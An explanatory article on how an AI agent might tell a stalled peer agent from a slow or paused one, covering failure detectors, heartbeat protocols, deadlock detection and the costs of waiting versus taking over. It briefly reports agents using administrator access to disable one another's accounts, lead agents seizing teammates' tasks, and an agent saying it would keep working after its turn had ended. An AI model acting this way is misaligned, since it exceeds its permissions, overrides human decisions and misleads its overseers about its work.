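# When another agent stops responding: should an AI agent wait, escalate or act alone?

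## What it means for a peer agent to stall, and what the waiting agent can do

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools, passes messages and enforces limits such as how long a command may run. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that joins the two. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far, and the model returns either a final answer or an action, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the task ends. If the loop breaks, the agent stops, and the model cannot detect this.

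An agent works for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on. Principals rarely watch every step. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that maintain a codebase, each with its own task and schedule, while people set the goals and review the output.

Large jobs often need more than one agent, mainly for speed. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes experiments at the coding-tool company Cursor and reports that single agents were slow on complex projects. Hundreds of agents working at once then wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week.

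Agents that share a job depend on each other because some parts of it need the results of others. An orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects the results, often manages this. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the orchestrator starts a helper for one bounded job, and the helper shuts down after returning its result. Other workers keep running and take on job after job. The orchestrator has more trouble telling when each of these workers is done, because one may finish in two minutes and another in twenty.

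A peer agent is another agent that the task depends on and that the waiting agent has no authority over. Two workers under one orchestrator are peers, and so are agents that serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each acted for one user while drawing on a shared budget or calendar, with no common goal built in. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle when the others are long-lived peers with goals of their own. In any pair of agents, one may end up waiting on another whose state it cannot see, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, point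 out that *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 pairs for 6 agents and 1,225 for 50.

### A database migration goes quiet

Suppose a company gives connected jobs to two agents, A and B. Agent B is migrating a database, which means rearranging the stored data into a new layout, table by table. Partway through, some tables are in the new layout and others are still in the old one. Agent A must deploy a new version of the company's software that works only with the new layout, so A cannot start until B has finished. The engineer who assigned both jobs gave neither agent authority over the other, and checks in every two hours. A shared task list shows the migration under B's name. A has asked B to tell it when the migration is done, and has heard nothing.

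B has stalled if it is failing to make progress that A needs, whatever the cause. Gosmar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an agent that is alive but not advancing, and they exclude tasks that wait by design, such as those awaiting human approval. The broader sense fits A's position better, because the release is equally late whether or not B is still running. Silence alone does not show that B has stalled.

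### What the silence can mean

B may have crashed, or it may have hung, which is harder to spot. Chen and colleagues describe a case in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a command ran past its time limit and the harness killed the main process, but a child process survived and held the output channel open. The harness kept waiting for an end-of-output signal that never came, and the agent stayed in its "working" state. In another Codex case, the agent wrote that it was continuing and would report when the work was complete, but its turn had already ended and it did no further work. So even a reassuring last message from B would be weak evidence that B is still working. The harness may also have removed B. In a simulated clinic that Paliskara and colleagues built, the harness retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, and some later calls to retired agents went unanswered.

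B may simply be slow. A large table takes a long time to copy, and a model provider can delay B by limiting its request rate, even when B's own process is working normally. Gosmar and colleagues write, "A crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one." Someone who sees only the messages between agents cannot tell whether B is still working or has stopped.

B may itself be waiting. Google Cloud's list of task states includes one for an interrupted task that needs more information, and the ASP proposal adds states for tasks that await human approval, sit in a queue behind other tasks or depend on work passed to another agent. B may even be waiting for A. Perhaps B asked which customer fields the new release needs, and A never saw the question. *SyncPlan* (2026), a method for coordinating several agents through long plans, uses a graph with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it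 waits for. If the arrows form a closed loop, no agent in the loop can proceed, so the software searches for loops as the agents run. *AutoSwarm* (2026) checks before a required wait begins that the recipient can answer without first needing the asker's work.

A peer may seem to stall because the message never reached it. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, sorted 944 problem reports from 21 projects. The largest category, at 22%, was orchestration and execution, where the most common problems were failures of coordination and handoff. One report traces a breakdown between agents to a network proxy. Messages can also be lost because of deliberate settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a receiving session may deliver a message, hold it for the user's approval or refuse it, according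 to Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging*. By default, an approval request that nobody answers can expire after five minutes, and the message is then lost. To other sessions on the same machine, a session set to refuse messages looks the same as one that accepts them.

B may also have finished its task without word reaching the waiting agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that agents sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as complete, which blocks every task that depends on them, and it advises the user to check whether the work is done.

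B may have declined the job, perhaps because the migration would delete records that the company must keep. An agent that declines normally reports it, and Google Cloud's list includes a state for this, but the report may not go to A. Gosmar and colleagues note that under A2A, a common protocol for delegating tasks between agents, only the client that submitted a task can see its state. If the engineer gave B the migration, B's refusal goes to the engineer, and A hears nothing until the engineer next checks in.

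Finally, a person may have paused B on purpose. The engineer might have noticed customer records going missing and stopped the migration to investigate.

In all these cases, A sees the same entry on a task list and gets no reply, but the responses that would help are very different.

| Why B is silent | What would help | What a takeover by A would do |
|---|---|---|
| B crashed or hung | Find out how far the migration got, then restart it or replace B | Get the work moving, provided A knows where B stopped |
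| B is slow | Wait | Put two agents to work on the same tables at once |
| B needs an approval or an answer | Supply it, or alert whoever can | Bypass the approval, or run into the same gap |
| B never got the message | Send it again by another route | Do a job that B would have done on request, and may yet start |
| B finished, but its report went astray | Check the database, then deploy | Migrate data that B has already migrated |
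| B declined | Learn the reason and take it to the engineer | Carry out work that B may have had good grounds to refuse |
| A person paused B | Leave the migration alone and ask that person | Override a human decision |

A crash and a pause are the hardest pair to tell apart. In both, the migration has stopped and B does not answer, so A could not distinguish them even with proof that nothing is running.

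### What the waiting agent can do

A can wait, which risks only delaying the release. Waiting agents usually have a timeout, a length of silence after which they change what they do. Some systems also give them a heartbeat, a regular signal that the other process is still running. Claude Code lets one session request a single notice when another next goes idle or exits. According to Anthropic, if no notice comes within 12 hours, the harness drops the request and notifies the agent that made it, so that it does not wait forever.

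A can send B a query, which sometimes ends the stall by itself. In Claude Code, a message starts a new turn in an idle session, and within an agent team it can wake a teammate that is waiting to retry a failed request. Repeating the same query achieves less, because the harness drops identical repeats that arrive close together.

A can turn to other work, such as drafting the release notes or testing parts of the software that do not touch the database. *AutoSwarm* supports this by suspending the step that needs the missing reply and letting unrelated work continue.

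A can prepare a reversible substitute, a stand-in for B's result that it can throw away. It might copy the database, run the migration on the copy and test the new software there, so the live tables stay as B left them. If B then reports success, A deletes the copy and has lost only some computing time.

A can escalate, which means passing the decision to a person or agent with the authority to make it. In *AutoSwarm*, the responsible agent's superior receives the original objective, the missing information, the name of the agent that should have supplied it and the evidence so far. The superior can seek clarification, assign a replacement or revise a dependency that no longer makes sense. A's engineer may be two hours away, so A would start by sending a message and then wait longer.

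A can also take over, which means doing, cancelling or replacing B's work without B's agreement. It might end B's process and run the rest of the migration itself. When a teammate stops after an error, Anthropic advises the user to give it new instructions or start a replacement. That is ordinary management for someone in charge of the team, but A is not in charge. A can freely combine the other five options, for example by querying B and messaging the engineer while it tests on a copy, but a takeover is hard to reverse once A has changed the live tables.

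### Two ways to be wrong

Premature takeover is the error of taking over from a peer that was still working or that someone had paused on purpose. If B is halfway through a table when A starts on it, they may convert the same rows twice or overwrite each other's changes, and the company may have to restore the database from a backup. Needless wait is the error of waiting when the peer would never answer and a permitted action was available. If B crashed in the first minute and A had permission to restart it, A gained nothing by waiting two hours. The result may be only a late release, but if the release closes a security hole, customers stay exposed for those two hours.

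Current agents sometimes act when they should wait, and sometimes wait too long. The lead agent in a Claude Code team sometimes starts on its teammates' tasks itself, and Anthropic suggests a sentence the user can type to tell it to wait. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, gave agents a tool for waiting on another agent's work and found that they rarely used it. When a small error blocked everyone, many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other's changes. In an earlier design from the same project, agents had to lock a shared file before changing it. Twenty agents then produced only as much as one to three would, and spent most of their time waiting. Some agents failed while still holding the lock. These experiments used models from around the turn of 2026, such as GPT-5.2, so they show that the errors occur but are weak evidence of how often newer models make them.

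Both definitions depend on facts that A doesn't have when it decides, so a careful agent will sometimes commit one of the two errors, and a reckless one will sometimes avoid both. The definitions also don't cover every bad choice. Suppose B has crashed and A finishes the migration without permission. A had no right to do this, but it isn't a premature takeover, because nobody was still working and nobody had ordered a pause.

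### Failure, ability and entitlement

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether B has failed, whether A can do B's work, and whether A is allowed to do it. A answers the first with evidence. The second depends on A's tools, access and knowledge, including whether it knows where B stopped. The third depends on what the principal has approved.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. If deployment requires an account that can write to every table, A can run the migration even if nobody meant it to. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, agents whose task was to migrate a program on a shared machine used their administrator access to disable one another's accounts. A may also be entitled to take over when B hasn't failed. If the engineer has told A to take over after an hour of silence, and B is merely slow, A follows its instructions but still takes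 over prematurely. Or B may have failed and A may have full permission, but A cannot safely continue because it has no record of which tables B had converted.

Agents cannot always settle the third question between themselves, either. In Claude Code, a message from another agent never counts as the user's consent, and Anthropic's rules bar an agent from getting around a denial by passing the denied action to a teammate. So if B responds again and tells A to go ahead with the migration, A learns only that B is running and willing to hand over the work. A still needs any permission that only the engineer can give, unless the migration already falls within A's scope of autonomy, which is the set of actions, costs and time limits that its principal approved in advance.

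## Telling a stalled agent from a slow one

Suppose agent A has heard nothing from agent B for an hour. B may have crashed in the first minute, or it may be migrating a large table and due to report in five minutes. A has seen the same things in both cases, so any rule it follows will lead it to do the same thing in both. If A takes over after an hour, it will disrupt the migration if B is still working, but if A waits until B answers, it will wait forever if B has crashed. Changing the hour to a day doesn't help, because B's report could take longer than that.

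This argument holds only if there is no limit on how long work or messages can take. If B had to send a message at least every ten minutes while it worked, and no message took more than a minute to arrive, then more than eleven minutes of silence would prove that something had broken. AI agents rarely come with such guarantees. One model call may take seconds or many minutes, and a single database command may run for hours.

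### What the 1985 impossibility result shows

Computer scientists call a system asynchronous if nothing limits how long a message or a step of computation can take. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves the best-known theorem about such systems. The theorem is about consensus, in which several processes (running programs) each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one value. Databases face this problem when the machines that took part in an update must all keep it or all discard it.

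The theorem's requirements for a protocol are weak. Processes that decide must choose the same value, each value must be a possible outcome, and at least one process must eventually decide. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and at most one process stops. But the processes are deterministic, cannot use timeouts because they have no synchronized clocks, and cannot detect that another process has stopped. Under these conditions, every protocol that meets the first two requirements has a possible run in which no process ever decides.

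The proof constructs such a run. Call a state open if both outcomes are still possible. Some starting state must be open. If none were, changing the starting values one process at a time would eventually produce two states that differed in only one process's value, with one bound to end in 0 and the other in 1. If that process never took a step, the others would run identically from both states and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open state, the system can deliver any given message and still be in an open state, if other steps happen first in the right order. Repeating this delivers every message and keeps every process running without ever reaching a decision. No process crashes in this run, but the protocol has to allow for a crash, so it cannot wait to hear from every process, and bad timing is then enough to keep it undecided.

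The theorem shows that every protocol has an undecided run, but not how often one occurs. Fischer and colleagues say it does not make such problems unsolvable in practice. They suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also give a protocol that always works if a majority of processes are running at the start and none stops later. The theorem does not prove that a dead process looks like a slow one, which follows directly from its assumptions.

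The result matters once A and B must agree on which of them owns the migration. Without assumptions about timing, no deterministic procedure can guarantee both that they never disagree and that they eventually decide. A can still wait or message the engineer without consensus.

### Completeness and accuracy

A detector that sometimes makes mistakes can still be useful. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied detectors in which each process keeps a list of the others it suspects of having crashed, and can take a name off the list again. They judge a detector by two properties:

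- Completeness concerns missed crashes. In the strong form, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process, and never stops suspecting it.
- Accuracy concerns wrong suspicions. In the strictest form, no process suspects another before it crashes. A milder form allows mistakes for a while, but requires that from some moment on, no working process suspects another working process.

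Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A detector that always suspects every process is complete, but Chandra and Toueg point out that it is useless. One that never suspects any process is perfectly accurate but misses every crash. Real detectors fall between these extremes, usually because they rely on a timeout. A shorter timeout catches crashes sooner but suspects more working processes.

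Chandra and Toueg describe a timeout that adjusts itself. Each process regularly announces that it is alive. If process A hears nothing from process B within the timeout, A suspects B of having crashed. If an announcement then arrives, A withdraws the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for B. In many practical systems the wrong suspicions eventually stop, although no algorithm can guarantee this in a fully asynchronous system. But each wrong suspicion makes A slower to notice if B later crashes.

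They also proved that even a very poor detector is enough for consensus if a majority of processes keep working. It must eventually detect every crash and stop suspecting at least one working process, but it may go on wrongly suspecting all the others. If the detector fails to do this, their algorithms may never reach a decision, but they still won't reach conflicting ones, because a process that suspects another merely stops waiting for its message. Taking over lacks this protection, because A may corrupt live tables if it wrongly suspects B. An older system called Isis dealt with wrong suspicions by forcing the suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true, but A has no authority to crash B.

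In this theory, a crashed process never comes back. If the engineer pauses B and restarts it the next day, B counts as slow, even though it looks crashed overnight.

### Heartbeats, and how suspicious to be

Most detectors use heartbeats. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes the standard scheme, in which B sends A a short message at a fixed interval, say every 10 seconds. A restarts a timer whenever a message arrives, and starts to suspect B if the timer reaches a timeout, say 25 seconds. With these numbers, and ignoring transit time, A detects a crash 15 to 25 seconds after it happens, depending on how long B survived after its last heartbeat. A 12-second timeout would cut the delay to between 2 and 12 seconds, but a single lost heartbeat would then make A suspect B even if B was still working.

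The 25 seconds follows the rule in the Agent Status Protocol (ASP), the standard proposed by Gosmar and colleagues. Under ASP, agents report to a status server, which labels an agent "unreachable" after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without any message. This allows for one lost heartbeat and some variation in delivery. Agents choose their own interval, up to 300 seconds, so the server can take up to 12.5 minutes to label a silent agent unreachable.

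A fixed timeout has to suit every network condition and every use. The phi accrual detector avoids this by reporting a level of suspicion, called phi, and leaving each application to choose its own threshold. It works in four steps:

1. A records when each heartbeat arrives and keeps the most recent gaps between them.
2. From these gaps, A estimates how long a working B usually takes to send the next heartbeat. Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, a widely available implementation, fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them.
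3. When *t* seconds have passed since the last heartbeat, A works out *P*(*t*), the probability that a heartbeat would arrive even later than this.
4. A computes phi(*t*) = −log₁₀ *P*(*t*), so each extra point of phi means a tenfold smaller probability.

The chance of a wrong suspicion is about 10% if A suspects B when phi reaches 1, and about 0.1% if A waits until phi reaches 3. The table shows examples for heartbeats that arrive every 10 seconds on average. One column is for regular gaps, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the next is for irregular gaps, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The last column gives the number of wrong suspicions to expect over two hours, in which a healthy B sends 720 heartbeats.

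| Phi | Chance that a heartbeat comes even later | Silence needed, regular gaps | Silence needed, irregular gaps | Wrong suspicions in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.3 s | 15.1 s | 72 |
| 2 | 1% | 12.3 s | 19.3 s | 7 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 13.1 s | 22.4 s | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 14.3 s | 27.1 s | 0.007 |

The percentages describe how a working B behaves. The probability that B is still working also depends on how often B crashes. Suppose B crashes in one gap out of every 10,000. In the same 10,000 gaps, a working B will be late enough for phi to reach 3 about ten times. So when phi reaches 3, the chance that B has crashed is about 1 in 11.

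Hayashibara and colleagues illustrate the use of several thresholds with a master program that assigns jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, the master stops sending new jobs to a worker. At a moderate level, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and reassigns them, and at a high level it removes the worker. A lacks the master's authority but could also respond in stages, for example by querying B at a low phi and alerting the engineer at a higher one. The right thresholds depend on how much harm waiting would do.

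The designers tested their detector for a week on a link between Japan and Switzerland, with about ten heartbeats a second, nearly 6 million in total. It performed about as well as earlier detectors that adapt their timeouts, so its advantage was flexibility. In Cassandra, a distributed database, a threshold of 5 detects a failure in about 10 to 15 seconds, according to the University of Illinois' *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*.

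Some engineers doubt that phi is worth the trouble. A developer's ticket, Assembla's *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, objects that measured heartbeat delays do not generally follow a normal distribution, and that most users care about response times and have little use for probabilities. The first objection is probably stronger for AI agents. If B sends a heartbeat each time it finishes a step, the gaps depend on the step, and the times for a hundred small tables are little help in predicting how long a huge one will take. B could keep its heartbeats regular by sending them from a separate part of its software, but they would then be weaker evidence about the migration's progress.

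### Running without making progress

A heartbeat shows that some part of B's software is running. If a separate thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the rest) sends the heartbeats, they can continue long after the main loop has jammed. Gosmar and colleagues similarly criticize web services' health checks, which report only whether a process is alive and ready for requests. An agent can pass such a check while its task waits for an approval or its model provider refuses its requests.

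ASP therefore tracks progress separately, as an optional feature. The agent keeps a counter, raises it whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message, and includes the current count in every heartbeat. When the agent registers, it also tells the server how long the counter may stay unchanged. If the counter doesn't rise within that time, the server labels the agent "stalled" until a heartbeat brings a higher count.

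The rule applies only while the agent has at least one task listed as "working" or "retrying". Tasks that wait by design do not trigger the label, because otherwise every agent that asked a person for permission would soon look broken.

| What B is doing | Heartbeats | Counter | What ASP would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has crashed | Stop | No new values | Unreachable |
| Its main loop has jammed, but a separate thread sends heartbeats | Continue | Still | Stalled |
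| It is copying one very large table | Continue, if a separate thread sends them | Still until the copy ends | Working, then stalled if the copy outlasts the declared time |
| It is waiting for the engineer's approval | Continue | Still | Awaiting approval |
| It is repeating a command that always fails | Continue | Rises | Working or retrying |

The third and fifth rows show the limits of counting completed steps, since one long command looks like a stall and a pointless loop looks like progress. For long commands, Gosmar and colleagues recommend setting the declared time separately for each agent and, where useful, each type of task. Agents can also attach a short code to a heartbeat, for example to show that a tool call is in progress. Loops are harder to catch. An agent can declare a maximum duration for a task, after which the server may mark it as timed out, but this works only if someone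 can estimate the duration in advance. For a migration, the number of rows converted would be a better measure of progress than the number of steps completed.

ASP could help A tell a crash from a deliberate pause, the hardest pair from the previous section, because it has a separate "paused" state for agents that an operator has suspended. But A would have to read the whole record, because the stall rule is based on the state of B's task, not on whether B is paused. If the engineer pauses B and its task stays listed as "working", the server will eventually show B as both paused and stalled. An agent that read only the "stalled" label could override the engineer's decision.

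The server may also probe an unreachable agent directly, if the agent supports it. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in its reporting, and the agent itself may be fine. A can also report that its calls to B have timed out. The server shows such reports next to B's own account without replacing it, which is sensible, since A's network connection could be the real problem.

ASP is at version 0.1, and its designers list trials with independent users as future work. It also depends on information from inside the agent's software. If B's operator has not set up this reporting, A can only guess from B's silence.

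### Agents that respond but work badly

B might also answer every message and complete every step while converting the data wrongly. Engineers call this a gray failure, meaning that a system stays available but no longer does its job properly. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI agents whose work becomes persistently worse than usual, for example because of stale memory, a faulty tool or a change in the underlying model. A single wrong answer does not count, since healthy agents also make mistakes. Neither heartbeats nor a count of completed steps can reveal a gray failure.

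MeshHeal looks for gray failures by having agents review one another's work. A neighbouring agent with the right skills scores each output three times on a scale from 0 to 1. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers score the output, exchange explanations and score it again. If their average is then 0.40 or lower, they correct the output before anyone uses it.

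These checks protect the current task. To find agents that have become persistently worse, MeshHeal also compares each agent's recent scores with those of healthy neighbours doing the same kind of work. An agent that falls somewhat behind gets extra review. If an agent falls far behind twice in a row, MeshHeal isolates it by giving it no more ordinary work. An isolated agent becomes eligible for a test job after every ten tasks, so that it can return once it has recovered.

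Chen and colleagues tested this on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge questions with six agents, two of them degraded by swapping a strong model for a very weak one. MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly, against 80.7% for the best rival system, and used less than half as many tokens (the units of text that models process). In a separate mathematics test, it isolated the two degraded agents after an average of 8 and 12 tasks. After their strong models came back, it took about 45 tasks to return them to normal work. With one pair of models, a simpler rule that used a fixed score instead of comparing agents with their neighbours wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, while MeshHeal isolated none.

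The degradation in these tests was severe. In an audit, reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. A milder decline would be harder to spot. The method also needs a history of similar tasks, and A has only one migration to judge B by. But A can still check the work itself, for instance by comparing a sample of converted rows with the originals.

### Agents that wait for each other

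Sometimes every agent is healthy but none will ever finish, because they are waiting for one another in a circle. Suppose A is waiting for B's migration, B is waiting for an agent C to list which customer fields to keep, and C is waiting for A's release to see which fields the software uses. B and C could both truthfully report that they are waiting by design, so ASP would not classify either as stalled.

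*SyncPlan* searches for such loops as agents run, which is possible because its plans state every wait explicitly. A wait step names the other agent, one of that agent's steps, and whether that step has to start or finish. When C begins to wait for A, the software follows the existing arrows from A. Here they run from A to B and from B to C, so an arrow from C to A would close the loop. The software then requests a new plan from the central planner. In practice each agent waits for at most one other, so the search never takes more steps than there are agents.

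Unlike silence, a closed loop of waits proves that more waiting is useless, provided that the recorded waits are up to date and no agent in the loop gives up or finds another way. The absence of a loop doesn't prove that waiting will help, because a chain of waits can end at a crashed agent and leave every agent behind it stuck. *SyncPlan* also leaves out agents that are waiting for something other than an agent, such as a change in their surroundings.

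If B asked A a question and the message was lost, the software can draw the arrow only if B's wait is recorded somewhere. ASP's recommended code for waiting on a peer does not identify the peer, so it would not be enough to draw the graph.

*SyncPlan* reports tests in two video games. In the harder one, a team game called Honor of Kings, the trained version of the system completed 86.3% of its tasks, while rival systems completed at most 71.4%. These figures are for the whole system. The main comparisons removed or replaced other parts of it but kept the loop search, so they do not show how much the search contributed.

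### Whether models notice faults themselves

These detectors run outside the model, which still has to respond to their reports and notice problems they miss. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how well models do this when a tool malfunctions. It used 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files or booking travel, and six models in three pairs. Each pair contained a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and an ordinary model from the same family.

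In most runs, the software around the tools introduced one fault, while the other runs had none, for comparison. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning that the agent received an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, or a rejected request after a change in the tool's required format. In the fourth, quiet kind, the tool seemed to work but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number altered by 20% to 60%. There were 1,920 runs in all, and Kraishan excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred. A separate model, not told which runs contained faults, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human judge's in 86% of the cases that both assessed.

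Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs with no fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they noticed a quiet fault. The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of each other, although the faults required quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of what a tool returns.

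Using reasoning models did not help. Their fault detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of their ordinary counterparts, and they recovered at about the same rate, although they were more likely to change their next action. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected, but this did not help either. Their detection rate for quiet faults was 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

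The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so current rates may well be higher. The judge also saw only what agents wrote, so it would have missed any agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it. Still, the gap between loud and quiet faults is large.

Kraishan tested tools, and a silent peer differs from both loud and quiet tool faults because it returns nothing. If the pattern carries over to peers, A's response depends heavily on how its harness presents the silence. A message that B has sent no heartbeat for 25 seconds resembles a loud fault, and A would probably react to it. A task list that still shows the migration as in progress resembles a quiet fault, because nothing about it looks wrong. This is a reason to have the harness watch for stalls and report them explicitly to the model.

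## Working out how long to wait

A harness may report that B has been silent for half an hour, but A still has to decide whether that is long enough to wait. A failure detector can estimate how suspicious the silence is, but how suspicious it must be before A should act depends on the costs of taking over too early and waiting too long. Suppose that each minute of delay costs the company $2 (*c*), and that taking over the migration would cost $60 in computing and model use (*K*). The calculations in this section assume that A has permission to take over. If it doesn't, A can use the numbers only to decide how urgently to escalate.

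### The ski-rental rule

One well-known rule needs no probabilities. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* describes the puzzle it comes from. A person goes skiing for an unknown number of days and can either rent skis each day or buy them once for a fixed price. Buying on the first day wastes money if the trip ends that evening, but always renting may cost many times the purchase price. The standard answer is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buy.

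For A, waiting is like renting and taking over is like buying, so it should wait *K*/*c* = 30 minutes and then act. If B reports within 30 minutes, A pays only for the delay, and no other choice would have been cheaper. If B stays silent, A pays $60 for the delay and another $60 for the takeover, when taking over at once would have cost only $60. So A never pays more than twice the cost of the best choice in hindsight.

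No other fixed timeout gives as good a guarantee. With a 10-minute timeout, A might spend $20 on waiting and $60 on a takeover just before B reports, which is four times the $20 it would have paid by waiting a moment longer. With a 60-minute timeout, A pays $180 if B is dead, three times the $60 it would have paid by taking over immediately.

A can do better on average by choosing its timeout at random. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) gives the best distribution, which here ranges from 0 to 30 minutes, with later times more likely. A's expected cost is then at most *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, times the hindsight cost. But A will occasionally draw a timeout of a minute or two and act far too soon. According to *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018), knowing the average wait can lower this factor further. If nine waits in ten average 10 minutes and the tenth lasts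 two hours, the overall average is 21 minutes and the factor falls to about 1.49.

A similar choice arises in operating systems when one thread needs a lock that another holds. The waiting thread can keep checking the lock, which wastes processor time, or go to sleep, which adds the time needed to switch threads. *Empirical studies of competitive spinning for a shared-memory multiprocessor* (Karlin, Li and colleagues, 1991) compared seven strategies, using measurements from five parallel programs. Checking for a while and then sleeping worked better than always sleeping at once, and strategies that adapted the checking time worked better than those that kept it fixed.

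### How damage breaks the guarantee

The factor of two holds only if each minute of waiting causes the same loss, the loss from a takeover is fixed, and A's behaviour doesn't affect how long B takes. *A Cooperative Approach to Two-Phase Waiting* disputes the last assumption, because programs that work together can influence how long they will wait in future. For example, A's own queries might slow B down.

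A more serious problem is that A can corrupt the database by taking over while B is still working, whereas buying skis does no damage if the trip then ends. Suppose two agents changing the same tables would cause $1,000 of damage (*H*). If A takes over after 30 minutes and B would have reported a minute later, the total cost is $1,120, about 18 times the $62 that waiting would have cost.

A longer timeout limits this loss but costs more when B is dead. The best worst-case compromise is to wait until the delay has cost √(*K*(*K* + *H*)), which here is $252, reached after 126 minutes. The guarantee is a factor of 1 + √(1 + *H*/*K*), or about 5.2. This factor grows without limit as *H* grows. If the damage is irreversible, such as the loss of customer records that have no backup, there may be no sensible figure for *H*, and the guarantee becomes worthless. A needs to consider how likely B is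 to be working.

### Weighing the chance that B is alive

If A can estimate probabilities, it can compare the expected cost of each choice. It should take over when

*c* × (expected remaining wait) > *K* + P(B is alive, given the silence) × *H*.

The left side is the loss from waiting until B reports or someone else settles the matter. The right side is the loss from the takeover itself plus the expected damage.

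Suppose there is a 10% chance that B died at the start, and that a live B takes 10 minutes on average to report. The engineer checks in after 120 minutes and, we assume for simplicity, resolves the problem with no further loss. Suppose also that reply times are exponentially distributed, so a live B is equally likely to report in the next minute however long A has waited. The chance that a live B is still silent after *t* minutes is then *e*^(−*t*/10).

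Out of 1,000 such migrations, B would be dead in 100. In the other 900, B would still be silent after 30 minutes about 5% of the time, or in 45 migrations. So if B is silent after 30 minutes, the chance that it is alive is 45 in 145, or 31%. A takeover would cost $60 plus 31% of $1,000, about $370. If A waits, it has a 69% chance of waiting the full 90 minutes for the engineer and a 31% chance of waiting about 10 more minutes for B. That averages 65 minutes and costs about $130, so A should keep waiting.

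After 60 minutes, only about 2 of the 102 silent agents are alive. Taking over now costs about $82 and waiting costs about $118, so A should take over.

At about 47 minutes, taking over becomes cheaper than waiting for the engineer, but A does better to wait a little longer in case B reports. Each extra minute costs $2, and a report during that minute saves $1,060 because A avoids both the takeover and the damage. Waiting another minute is therefore worthwhile while the chance of a report in that minute is above 1 in 530. Here the chance falls to that level after about 61 minutes. If A plans to take over then, its cost averages $38 across all cases, including those in which B reports early, compared with $42 if it always waits for the engineer. Being allowed to take over therefore saves only about $4 per migration in this example.

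Comparing one minute at a time also works when no engineer is due. The rule above fails in that case, because the possibility that B is dead makes the expected remaining wait infinite, so A would have to take over immediately.

The answer also depends heavily on *H*. If the damage would be $10,000 instead of $1,000, A should wait for the engineer throughout.

Deliberate pauses matter even more. For this calculation, a paused B counts as alive, because a takeover would override the decision of whoever paused it. But a paused B doesn't report, so a long silence never rules out a pause. Suppose the 10% of agents that stay silent are made up of 8% that are dead and 2% that are paused, and that overriding a pause does an extra $1,000 of damage. After an hour, 20 of the 102 silent agents are paused, and the expected cost of a takeover is about $277, against $118 for waiting. More silence barely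 changes this, since a fifth of the agents that never answer are paused. A should wait for the engineer or find another way to learn whether anyone paused B.

### Reply times with a heavy tail

Very long waits are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under an exponential one with the same average. Suppose the chance that a live B is still silent after *t* minutes is (1 + *t*/10)^(−2). The average reply time is still 10 minutes, but 1 in 49 live agents is silent after an hour, compared with 1 in 403 under the exponential distribution. The table shows the expected loss for each choice from the one-hour mark onward.

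| Silence so far | Exponential: chance B is alive | Wait | Take over | Heavy tail: chance B is alive | Wait | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 90% | $42 | $960 | 90% | $41 | $960 |
| 30 min | 31% | $130 | $369 | 36% | $135 | $420 |
| 60 min | 2% | $118 | $82 | 16% | $111 | $215 |
| 90 min | 0.1% | $60 | $61 | 8% | $59 | $143 |

If reply times are heavy-tailed, A should still be waiting at 60 minutes and should never take over before the engineer's check. If no engineer were due, it would be best for A to act at about 85 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for exponential reply times.

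With a heavy tail, the expected remaining wait also grows as the silence continues. Under the exponential distribution, a live B always needs another 10 minutes on average. Under this heavy-tailed one, a live B that has been silent for *t* minutes needs another *t* + 10 on average, so after an hour A should expect to wait 70 more. This makes sense if a long silence suggests that B has run into an unusually large table.

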